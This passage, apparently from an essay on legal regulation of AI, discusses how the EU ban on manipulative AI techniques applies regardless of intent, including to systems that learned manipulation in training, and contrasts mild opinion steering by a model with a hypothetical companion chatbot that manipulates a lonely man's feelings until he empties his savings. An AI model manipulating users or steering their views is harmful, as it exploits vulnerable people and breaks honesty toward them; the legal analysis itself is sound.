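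Intention matters less in this ban than in the American order, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. The ban applies if a technique is meant to distort behaviour or has that effect. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, a system may count as manipulative even if nobody meant it to be, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques in training.

Ordinary steering would more likely fail to meet the other conditions. If a writer ends up half a point more opposed to the death penalty, her opinion has changed, but it's hard to point to a decision that harmed her or anyone else. A model that favors some considerations, in text she can read and reject, also may not appreciably impair her ability to decide. The ban fits a case like a companion chatbot that manipulates a lonely man's feelings until he empties his savings account much better.
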